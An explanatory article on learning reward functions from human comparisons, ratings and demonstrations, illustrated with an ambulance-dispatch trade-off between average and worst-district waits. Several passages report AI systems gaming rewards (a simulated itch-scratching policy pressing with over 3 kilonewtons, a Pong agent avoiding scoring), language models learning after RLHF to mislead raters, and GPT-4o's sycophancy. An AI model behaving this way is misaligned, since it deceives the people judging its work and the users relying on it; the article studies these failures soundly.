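# Learning reward functions from human judgements, and their use for disputed objectives in emergency response

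## Why learn a reward function instead of writing one

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns by trial and error how to act. After each step it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Traditionally, an engineer writes the formula that calculates the reward, called the reward function. In reward learning, a computer fits this function to human judgements, such as people's choices between short recordings of the system at work. The approach suits tasks in which people can tell good behaviour from bad but cannot write a formula that rewards only the good. Emergency response adds a further difficulty because the people affected by decisions about ambulances, fire crews and epidemic measures disagree about what good behaviour is.

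### Situations, actions and returns

Consider a program that dispatches ambulances. The situation at any moment (research papers usually say "state") consists of the calls waiting and the position of every crew. An action sends a particular ambulance to a particular call, or moves an idle one. A policy is the rule by which the program picks an action in each situation, and a trajectory is one run of situations and actions from start to finish, such as a whole night of dispatching. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard definition of what a trajectory earns, its return:

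$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

Here $s_h$ is the situation at step $h$, $a_h$ is the action, $R(s_h, a_h)$ is the reward for that step and $H$ is the number of steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose each call is one step, the reward is minus the minutes the caller waits, and three callers in one night wait 5, 9 and 7 minutes. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is −21. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is about −18.8, partly because the third caller's seven minutes count as about 5.7. Choosing $\gamma$ therefore involves a judgement, even though it looks technical, because a value below 1 makes a wait late in the shift matter less than the same wait at the start, which few people would defend.

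The same policy must handle quiet nights and bad ones, so training aims for the highest expected return, which is the average over all the nights that could happen. Every possible policy can be ranked by that average. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that a different reward formula typically produces a different ranking, and that even a flawless training algorithm can do no better than the formula it maximises.

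### Two dispatch plans

A county might have to choose between two ambulance dispatch plans. Under plan A, an ambulance takes 7 minutes on average, and 16 in the worst-served district. Under plan B, the county average is 8 minutes and the average in that district is 11. If a tenth of the calls come from that district, switching from A to B shortens the average wait there by five minutes and lengthens it elsewhere by about one minute and forty seconds.

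If an engineer sets the reward to minus the waiting time, plan A scores −7 per call and plan B scores −8, so training on that reward leads to plan A. The engineer may have picked average time only because the dispatch log already records it, but the choice decides whether one district should wait longer so that the rest of the county waits less. Plan A is defensible because it gives callers the shortest total wait. A resident of the far district could object that the sixteenth minute of a wait does more harm than the seventh, or that everyone who pays for the service should get a tolerable response. The program will follow plan A even though nobody in the county has debated these objections.

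### Adding terms by hand

The obvious repair is to add a second term, so that the reward is minus the average wait, minus $w$ times the wait in the worst-served district. Plan A then scores $-7 - 16w$ and plan B scores $-8 - 11w$. The two tie at $w = 0.2$, so an engineer who sets $w$ to 0.1 gets plan A and one who sets it to 0.3 gets plan B. The engineer guesses the value, because $w$ expresses how much the county cares about its worst-served district compared with everybody else, and dispatch records don't contain that information.

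A full reward function for a self-driving car would have to cover progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, passengers' comfort and effects on people outside the car. Its stakeholders (everyone with a claim on the decision) include passengers, regulators and nearby residents. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for such cars and found that designers widely tuned rewards by trial and error. They found no research on how to measure whether a reward function fits its stakeholders' interests. Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded habits that usually accompany good driving. This is risky because a penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

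Language models can now do the tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods in which a model writes a reward as computer code, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly changed the coefficients, which probably explains why extra rounds helped less and less. Some policies also scored well through unwanted behaviour. One learned to scratch a simulated patient's itch and did well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two of the paper's authors rated how natural the recorded behaviour looked, so those ratings are weak evidence, but the force was measured in the simulator and does not depend on them.

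Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well by means the reward's designers did not want. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, traces it to the form of the reward. When the reward is a sum, each term adds points separately, so a policy can always score on side matters without doing the main task, and new weights only change which side matters earn the most points. The same source reports a reward that stayed at 0.50 while the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Changing the weight does work for the county's two fixed plans, since any weight above 0.2 produces plan B, but training searches through far more than two policies. If the formula also gives points for short drives and rested crews, the search may find a policy that leaves distant calls in the queue, and a weight that rules out that policy may favour another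 that no one has thought of.

The formula also gives zero weight to every effect it leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show mathematically how this can cause damage. In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, the reward includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$, and limited resources force trade-offs among all $L$. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute and score higher, so the state would not be final.

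Their worked example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. People's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement pushes those two to about 7.1 each and the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. In the county, ambulance hours are the limited resource, and the average-time reward has no separate term for the wait in the far district.

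The theorem applies only to optimisation that runs to completion, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving an attribute to its lowest possible value need not be a bad outcome. Their harsher result, in which people end up arbitrarily badly off, requires those lowest values to be low enough. A program that only chooses among existing ambulances can do less harm than that, though it could still leave one district waiting a very long time. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same model and finds conditions under which a proxy reward (the reward a system optimises in place of what people want) can be catastrophic even though it covers every attribute people care about.

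Writing a reward function carefully does help. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from objectives that people state, removes terms that measure the same thing twice, and then narrows the range of acceptable weights by asking people for their preferences. That last step makes the written reward partly a learned one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) goes further and treats any written reward only as evidence of what its designer wants, produced with particular scenarios in mind. For example, a formula that suited the county in an ordinary winter is weak evidence of what anyone would want in a flood.

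### What a comparison is evidence of

Replacing the engineer's guesses with people's answers requires knowing what those answers reveal. Suppose the county shows both plans to a resident of the worst-served district and she picks plan A. Her choice expresses a preference between two options, as they were described to her, on one occasion. The value behind it may be that an ambulance service should reach as many people as fast as it can. But she also has an interest in surviving a heart attack, and plan B serves that interest better because an ambulance would reach her five minutes sooner. Other people, including children, visitors and future residents, have an interest in the outcome but no recorded preference.

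Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates these notions and gives reasons why the first is a poor guide to the others. People sometimes prefer what harms them, and they have preferences about how others should live. They also adapt to deprivation and come to want less, as might a resident who has always waited sixteen minutes and no longer expects better. Preferences are hardest to infer from behaviour when the stakes are high, because few people ever make choices in an emergency that a researcher could observe. Using interests instead leaves a different problem, because the interests of the town and the far district conflict and somebody must decide how to trade one against the other. Gabriel argues that this decision requires a moral principle, which no method of learning from data can supply by itself.

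Lambert adds in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preferences change over time, possibly even while a person labels a long series of examples. He also warns that papers on human feedback use "value" to mean both a forecast of future reward, as in reinforcement learning, and a moral principle, as in debates about ethics, without always distinguishing the two.

Much current practice ignores these distinctions. According to the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026), most AI systems in large-scale use rest on the assumption that a system which follows people's preferences will also follow their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists two accompanying assumptions, that being rational means satisfying preferences as far as possible and that training on preference data is a sound way to make AI safe. *Beyond Preferences in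 AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic at all. Despite this criticism, comparisons are still quite useful as evidence, and they are often the best evidence a county can collect. But a finding that most respondents chose plan A shows only how those people answered that question, and the county would need a separate argument to establish whether A is fair to the far district.

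### From watching experts to asking people

The first attempts to learn a reward function inferred it from behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem of finding a reward function that explains optimal behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy then earns the maximum. A dispatcher who always sends the nearest ambulance may care about speed, fuel or following the protocol. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that may never recover the expert's true reward, but produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under that unknown reward. This is enough if the aim is to copy the expert, but it helps much less in a county where residents dispute how dispatchers work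 now. Kaufmann and colleagues also observe that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

In 2011 two groups, led by Akrour and by Cheng, independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people compare behaviours instead of demonstrating them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the idea work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. While a policy acts, people compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. At the same time, a computer keeps fitting a reward function, called the reward model, to their judgements, and the policy trains on the model's output. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks, though each result with human raters comes from a single run. Most of the raters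 were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their answers were usually between 50% and 100% as useful as answers that a computer derived from the true reward.

The more telling demonstration was a backflip, for which no obvious formula exists. A simulated one-legged robot learned it from 900 comparisons, which the researchers themselves supplied in under an hour. The method had failures too. In the video game Pong, when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, and played endless rallies. Early clips had shown the reward model only part of the game. (The labels in that test came from a computer, so human error played no part.)

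The method became widely used with language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains why it suits them. Writing text is a decision problem in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or part of a word, and the result is a longer text. Only the reward is unknown. No formula measures whether an answer is helpful, so developers have to learn a reward function from data.

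To apply the same method, the county would take five steps. It would collect people's judgements about pairs of plans or recorded nights, fit a reward model to them, and optimise a policy against that model. It would check the policy by some means other than the reward model, because a policy that exploits a fault in the model will still score well on it. It would also have to combine the judgements of people who disagree, which is easy to do without noticing. Suppose six residents in ten choose plan A, and the county fits one reward model to all the answers under the usual statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. Plan A then receives the higher reward and training produces plan A, as the average-time formula did.

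## What people are asked, and how their answers can mislead

The county first collects judgements. Residents could choose between two recorded nights, rate each night, or write down what they think. Dispatchers could handle a simulated night themselves, or step in whenever the program proposes something they disagree with. A computer can learn from all of these, but only by assuming something about how people arrive at their answers, and any error in that assumption carries over into the reward function.

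### Five kinds of feedback

A pairwise comparison, such as the choice between plans A and B, takes a few seconds and no training in dispatch, and people don't have to agree on what a rating of seven out of ten means. But each answer carries very little information. A resident who picks plan B may think it slightly better or vastly better than plan A, and if the plans differ in five respects, her answer doesn't show which of them decided her choice. She may also have no preference at all. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that learning from comparisons is reliable only if people have a preference between every pair of options, and that choice data cannot reveal when they have none.

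A rating also shows how strong a preference is, since a night marked 3 and a night marked 9 are clearly far apart. But people may not use the scale consistently. The same resident may give a mediocre night 7 after watching three disasters and 4 after watching three good nights. When the county combines ratings from many people, a habitually harsh marker is hard to tell from someone with a real grievance.

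A demonstration shows what a skilled person does in a given situation, including details nobody thought to ask about. But it takes up the expert's time and doesn't show why they acted as they did.

Dispatchers' corrections provide feedback mainly where the program makes mistakes. If a dispatcher overrides a proposal, the county learns that he thought another action was better in that exact situation. But he has to watch the program constantly, and when he lets a proposal through, it is hard to tell whether he approved of it or missed it because he was on the phone.

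A written explanation is the only one of the five that gives reasons. The resident's statement that "nobody should wait sixteen minutes" applies to plans she has never seen, whereas her choice of plan B covers only the two she compared. But explanations take time to write and read, and somebody has to translate them into a reward function. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Interviews can collect both reasons and comparisons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee, chose which of two patients should get a kidney, and discussed which facts about the patients mattered.

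Researchers have extended one formula to most of these kinds of feedback. It assumes that a person picks option $c$ with a probability that grows with the option's expected utility $U$:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she picks the best option more reliably. The option can be a clip, an action or a sentence, so a county could use the formula to pool different kinds of evidence. Its weakness is that it treats every mistake as random. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that people's mistakes are often systematic: the framing of a question sways them, they weigh losses more than equal gains, and they misjudge very small and very large probabilities. Misjudging probabilities is a problem for an emergency service, which exists largely to deal with rare and terrible events.

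### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

Comparisons raise a further question even when people answer carefully. Suppose a resident watches two short clips of dispatching and picks one. The usual assumption is that she adds up the rewards she sees in each clip, a sum called the partial return, and tends to choose the higher one. For clips 1 and 2,

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2)}}$$

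where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the two sums. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the decisions instead. Their measure is regret, the amount by which the actions in a clip fell short of the best available. If nothing random happens during the clip,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\Sigma + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

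Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return achievable from situation $s$ onwards. A clip of perfect decisions has zero regret. The same logistic curve applies, except that the person tends to choose the clip with less regret.

The two accounts can disagree about the same answer. Suppose a caller in the town centre has a sprained wrist, and one ambulance is nearby and another is farther away. In the "near" clip, the dispatcher sends the nearby ambulance and the caller waits 4 minutes. In the "far" clip, he sends the distant one and the caller waits 9 minutes, but the centre still has an ambulance nearby. Suppose also that the true reward is minus the number of minutes callers wait. With the best possible dispatching from then on, later callers will wait a total of 20 minutes after the near clip and 12 after the far one.

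The resident picks the far clip. Under partial return, the near clip scores −4 and the far clip −9, which gives her choice a probability of less than 1%. The best achievable total was −21. The far clip leads to that total and the near clip leads to −24, so the far clip has a regret of 0 and the near clip a regret of 3. Under regret, her choice has a probability of about 95%.

An algorithm that assumes partial return would therefore reject the true reward. To fit her answer, it would have to add a term that favours the far clip, such as a bonus of more than five points for having an ambulance parked in the centre. A policy trained on that bonus could score well by leaving an ambulance parked while calls wait, though the resident cared only about waiting times. Conversely, if she counts only the minutes on screen and picks the near clip, an algorithm that assumes regret would infer from her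 answer that leaving the town centre uncovered does little harm.

Judging by regret is harder for people, because they have to recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes less plausible as expertise falls. For example, a resident might miss the uncovered centre that an experienced dispatcher would notice.

The accounts also differ in how much a computer could learn from unlimited answers. Knox and colleagues prove that answers based on regret always identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Answers based on partial return may not. Suppose an ambulance run ends when the patient reaches hospital. A reward of −1 per minute favours arriving quickly, while a reward of +1 per minute favours never arriving. Switching between these rewards changes the totals for any two clips of equal length by the same amount, so comparing such clips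 can't distinguish the two rewards.

Comparisons from perfectly consistent raters can also fail to show which action is best. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble either wins $r$ or loses 10, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking only if $r$ exceeds 10, but a consistent rater ranks the win above the safe action and the safe action above the loss whether $r$ is 9 or 11. Some inconsistency helps, because how often a rater makes mistakes shows how far apart the rewards are. When each clip contains a single step, as in most training of language models, partial return gives no information about the discount factor. All these proofs show only which rule would be more informative if people followed it.

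### Which account people follow

To find out what people do, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants learned to drive a delivery van across a ten-by-ten grid with coins to collect and roadblocks to avoid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost one or two. Each participant then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

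Everyone had been taught the same reward, so the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip and compare the predictions from each account with people's answers. They scored each account by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what people chose. On answers held back from the fitting, partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 54%, 57% and 50%. Regret predicted the answers better, but both accounts left a great deal unexplained.

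With training sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret account more often led to a reward whose best policy drove nearly as well as possible. With about 180 or more answers, both accounts did. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial return account, which produced policies worse than random driving without it. The participants all knew the dollar value of everything on the map, so the study tested how people judge behaviour when their values are settled.

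In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a follow-up revised in April 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people answer instead of describing it better. They used the same kind of delivery game and compared each altered procedure with a control group.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
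|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the calculated figure beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught it in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Small, not significant |

Displaying the figures requires knowing the true reward, so it only shows that people can be swayed. Training is practical, but people who had learned to apply partial return followed it closely and their answers still produced worse reward functions than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the gaps in what partial return can identify. In the experiment with two games, people who had learned to apply regret reported more trouble concentrating, so fatigue may explain why no effect appeared.

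The experiment on question wording is the most relevant to a county. Researchers asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" and asked the other groups either which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making. Changing only the wording changed some answers, though with nine people per group the size of the effect is uncertain. A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, to separate good decisions from lucky ones. The researchers asked people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping they would judge the van's prospects at the end of the clip, including the effects of luck. However, the only significant shift was towards regret, which ignores luck.

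A county may learn different reward functions from the same residents depending on whether it asks them which night turned out better or which dispatcher made better decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work in which people changed their answers because they believed the answers would train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

### The same person on another day

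Most surveys ask each person a question only once. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* observes that methods for training language models likewise treat preferences as static. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether moral preferences are stable by asking people the same questions ten times over two weeks.

Participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions included the years of life each patient would gain, their time on the waiting list and their number of dependants. Each session had 60 cases, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and their details in a different order. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for a larger one, and analysed the answers of the 19 and 52 who completed at least half the questions. They defined stability as the share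 of times a person chose the patient they picked most often. Someone who picks the same patient eight times in ten is 80% stable, and the lowest possible score is 50%.

In the larger study, stability exceeded 99% on easy cases, where nearly everyone agreed, but fell to between 86% and 88% on the three contested cases. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer to any repeated case. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause. In one contested case, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual ones. People wavered most when the two patients came out nearly equal under the weights inferred from their other choices.

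The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, predictions from models of the same person on different days matched for about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the roughly 73% for models of different people. Much of the apparent change in people's judgements came from fitting models to limited data, since even models fitted to an artificial decision-maker with fixed rules matched for only 89% of pairs. The participants were Americans with no stake in the outcome, and transplant patients or doctors might waver less, or differently.

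Repeating a question can make some answers more reliable. If a person gives her usual answer 86% of the time and her lapses are independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 95% of the time. Repetition doesn't help when a person is truly split, because her answers will stay divided about evenly however many times she is asked. A county can't avoid unstable answers by asking only easy questions, because the difficult cases show where a person's trade-offs lie and are therefore the most useful for training a reward model.

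Averaging over many people has the same limits and adds another. In one contested case, patient A received 52.9% of all choices, although the average person departed from their own usual answer about 14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues doubt that so narrow a majority means much. They also warn that pooling can drown out minorities, which is a problem of how judgements are combined as well as how they are measured. Shared mistakes are the worst problem. If each of 101 residents independently has a 60% chance of being misled by the same recording, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and adding raters will make the county more confident in a false answer.

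Some inconsistent answers form a cycle, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends a way of asking that makes cycles impossible. After each answer, a computer works out what follows logically, so a person who has chosen A over B and B over C is never asked to compare A with C. This saves effort and produces consistent data, but a mistake in an early answer carries over into the answers inferred from it. The method also hides any cycles that would have appeared, which are a useful sign that the person has no settled view.

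### Training that exploits raters' mistakes

Training also pushes a policy towards behaviour that raters approve of only because they misjudge it, since the policy earns reward for whatever they approve of. This can happen even when the reward model reproduces their answers perfectly.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed the case of raters who see only part of what happened, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their raters form sensible beliefs about the rest and judge accordingly. The return that such raters perceive can be broken down as

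$$\text{perceived return} = \text{true return} + \text{overestimate} - \text{underestimate}$$

Training raises the return that raters perceive, which is the true return plus any overestimate and minus any underestimate. If the true return falls, either the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk. Suppose the county's raters judge each night from a recording of the screen that lists open calls. A program that may merge duplicate calls could merge two real ones, making the night look better on the screen than it was. Underestimates cause waste. If the screen doesn't show that a nurse has already helped a caller by phone, raters may think the service ignored him, and the program can score better by sending an ambulance he doesn't need. Lang and colleagues show that modelling what raters could see sometimes makes it possible to recover the true reward, but that in other cases no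 number of such answers is enough. The county would do better to add hospital outcomes to the recordings.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found the effect in experiments with people. Participants had between three and ten minutes to judge a language model's answers to questions about long texts, or its computer programs. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing participants but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead. Those models are long out of date, but the cause was the participants' limited time, which newer models don't change.

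In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed what they said. OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Users in small trials seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could have blocked the release.

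Later research suggests that users' approval is a poor safeguard against this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers about personal conflicts made people more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They still rated those answers as better and trusted the model more. A dispatch program that only assigns ambulances has little opportunity to flatter anyone, but it would have plenty if it also wrote a summary of each night for the supervisors who rate it.

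### Whether preferences are the right target

Better questions and fuller recordings would make the answers more accurate, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that even a perfectly accurate record of preferences would be the wrong target. This is partly because a preference only ranks options and leaves out the reasons for the ranking. One resident may choose plan B because she thinks every taxpayer deserves a tolerable service, and another because his mother lives in the far district. They give the same answer but may disagree about a plan C. To predict what people would endorse in new cases, a system would need their reasons, which involve substantive concepts such as fairness or helpfulness. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) likewise calls for "thick" models of value that capture such reasons, and argues that both institutions and AI systems should follow them.

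The paper also holds that some values have no common scale. Its example is a choice between staying in a democracy with a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may rank neither option above the other without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus for one should decide the choice, but it usually wouldn't. A reward that assigns one number to each option cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

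*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly while interacting with a system. Giving people what they say they want therefore doesn't show whether the system respects them or has changed what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that systems instead follow standards for their role, negotiated among everyone with a stake in it. For a dispatch program, these standards would describe what a good dispatcher owes callers.

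Even the paper accepts learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a journey. It also observes that raters in RLHF seldom report what they personally want, and usually judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless. One can therefore reply that comparisons can serve as evidence about the standard without being the target themselves. The county could keep its method but ask which night came closer to what the service owes its callers.

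This reply covers only part of dispatch. The task is narrow, but the paper's concession excludes sharp moral dilemmas, and choosing between the town and the far district is one. Role standards don't remove the dilemma either. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that such standards can conflict, with no common scale for comparing them. A good dispatcher reaches callers as quickly as possible on average and leaves no district badly served, but plan A fulfills one of these duties better and plan B the other.

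Still, the program has to send each ambulance somewhere. Any policy it follows will trade the far district's waiting time against the town's, even if nobody believes the two can be compared, so refusing to set a weight doesn't avoid the trade-off. The objection does affect how the county should set the weight. The county can reasonably estimate it from residents' comparisons if they answer consistently and for reasons they stand by. If they waver, or say that neither plan is better, there may be no weight to discover, and someone accountable to the public has to choose one.

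## Fitting a reward model and training a policy on it

Once the county has its residents' answers, a computer fits a reward model to them and then searches for a policy that scores highly under that model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes this as the standard approach for language models. The arithmetic is the same for two dispatch plans and is short enough to do by hand.

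### From answers to weights

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each option has a reward $r$, and that a person's chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(B) - r(A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

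Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

Suppose the current reward penalises the average wait with a weight of 1 and the wait in the worst-served district with a weight of 0.3. Plan A scores $-7 - 0.3 \times 16 = -11.8$ and plan B scores $-8 - 0.3 \times 11 = -11.3$. B scores 0.5 higher, so the model predicts that a resident will choose B with probability 0.62.

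The computer compares such predictions with the real answers by means of the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the options people chose. The resident's answer adds 0.47 to the loss if she picks B and 0.97 if she picks A. Fitting the model means adjusting its weights to make the total loss as low as possible.

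Plan B saves five minutes in the far district and costs one minute on average, so its lead is $5w_2 - w_1$, where $w_1$ is the weight on the average and $w_2$ the weight on the far district. If the resident chooses B, one gradient step of size 0.1 changes the weights to

$$w_1 = 1 - 0.1 \times 0.38 \times 1 \approx 0.96, \qquad w_2 = 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.38 \times 5 \approx 0.49$$

The factor 0.38 is the probability the model had assigned to the other answer, so surprising answers move the weights further. With the new weights, B leads by about 1.48, and the predicted probability rises to 0.81.

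If she had chosen A, the same step would have lowered $w_2$ from 0.3 to about −0.01, and the reward would have increased with longer waits in the far district. No single answer should have that much influence. Taking smaller steps and averaging them over many answers reduces the risk, and the county could also rule out negative weights in advance.

An extension of the model, called the Plackett-Luce model, covers rankings. It treats a ranking of three plans as two choices, in which the resident picks the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. Suppose a plan C has an average wait of 7.5 minutes and a wait of 13 minutes in the far district. With the original weights of 1 and 0.3, the order B, C, A has a probability of about 24%, compared with 17% if the resident ranked the plans at random.

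*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the cross-entropy loss for noisy answers and a linear program for answers without mistakes. In the linear program, a choice of B requires that $5w_2$ exceed $w_1$. With real residents, the program would soon have no solution, because if one resident chooses A and another chooses B, their choices impose contradictory requirements. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

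### What comparisons leave open

Adding 100 to the scores of both plans changes no prediction, because the difference between them stays at 0.5, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's zero point. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove a more general version for language models. If two rewards differ by an amount that depends only on the user's request, they predict the same choices between answers to that request and lead to the same best policy under the usual training objective.

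The missing zero point therefore does little harm to training, but it means that plan B's score of −11.3 doesn't show whether B is a good service. Residents who choose B may think both plans unacceptable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure, and recommends checking how well the model predicts answers held back from fitting, whether its probabilities are accurate, and how policies trained on it behave.

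If some runs are longer than others, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which run earns more. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero and gave every run the same length. They fixed the length because ending a run early, for example when a robot fell, would have revealed something about the task that the policy was supposed to learn from raters alone.

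Trade-offs that no question tested are a more serious problem. Suppose 60% of residents choose A over B. Weights of 1 and 0.12 explain this result by putting A ahead by 0.4, but so do weights of 5 and 0.92. Plan C scores 0.14 below plan A under the first pair and 0.26 above it under the second. Another thousand answers about A and B would estimate the 0.4 more precisely without showing which pair is right. If A and B also require the same amount of overtime from crews, the answers provide no information about how residents would trade overtime against waiting.

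*ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point in general terms: learned scores can be meaningfully compared only between options or features that similar training questions connect. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that $p + 1$ well-chosen comparisons can be enough to learn a reward if the true reward is a weighted sum of $p$ known features. It adds that real datasets need many more, because nobody knows beforehand whether the reward has that form or which comparisons to choose.

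### Inferring a reward from what dispatchers do

The county also has years of records of what its dispatchers did. The simplest way to use them is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to give a high probability to the dispatcher's recorded action in each situation. Sun and van der Schaar give the example of ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988 that learned to mimic human drivers. Cloning needs no reward function, but it gives the policy little information about situations that aren't in the records.

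Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that explains the recorded behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts Ng and Russell's two motives for posing the problem in 2000, which were to model how people and animals learn and to obtain a reward from which a machine could learn to act well. They also expected a reward to describe behaviour more compactly than a policy does. If a bridge closes, for example, a dispatcher will send different ambulances to many addresses, but she probably still wants the same things. A computer with her reward function could train a new policy for the new road map.

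Most methods alternate between training a policy on the current reward and adjusting that reward to bring the policy's results closer to recorded behaviour, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). In the county, a computer might begin with a low weight on the far district and train a policy on that reward. If the district waits 16 minutes under this policy but averaged 13 on nights when dispatchers made the decisions, the computer raises the weight and trains again. It stops when the policy's results match the records.

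The match still doesn't single out one reward, since any constant reward, including zero, fits every policy equally well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) excludes such uninformative rewards by penalising those that make actions the experts never took look ideal, and by picking the reward that best separates the experts from a baseline known to be much worse. Both rules are sensible, but they are the researcher's choices rather than findings from the records.

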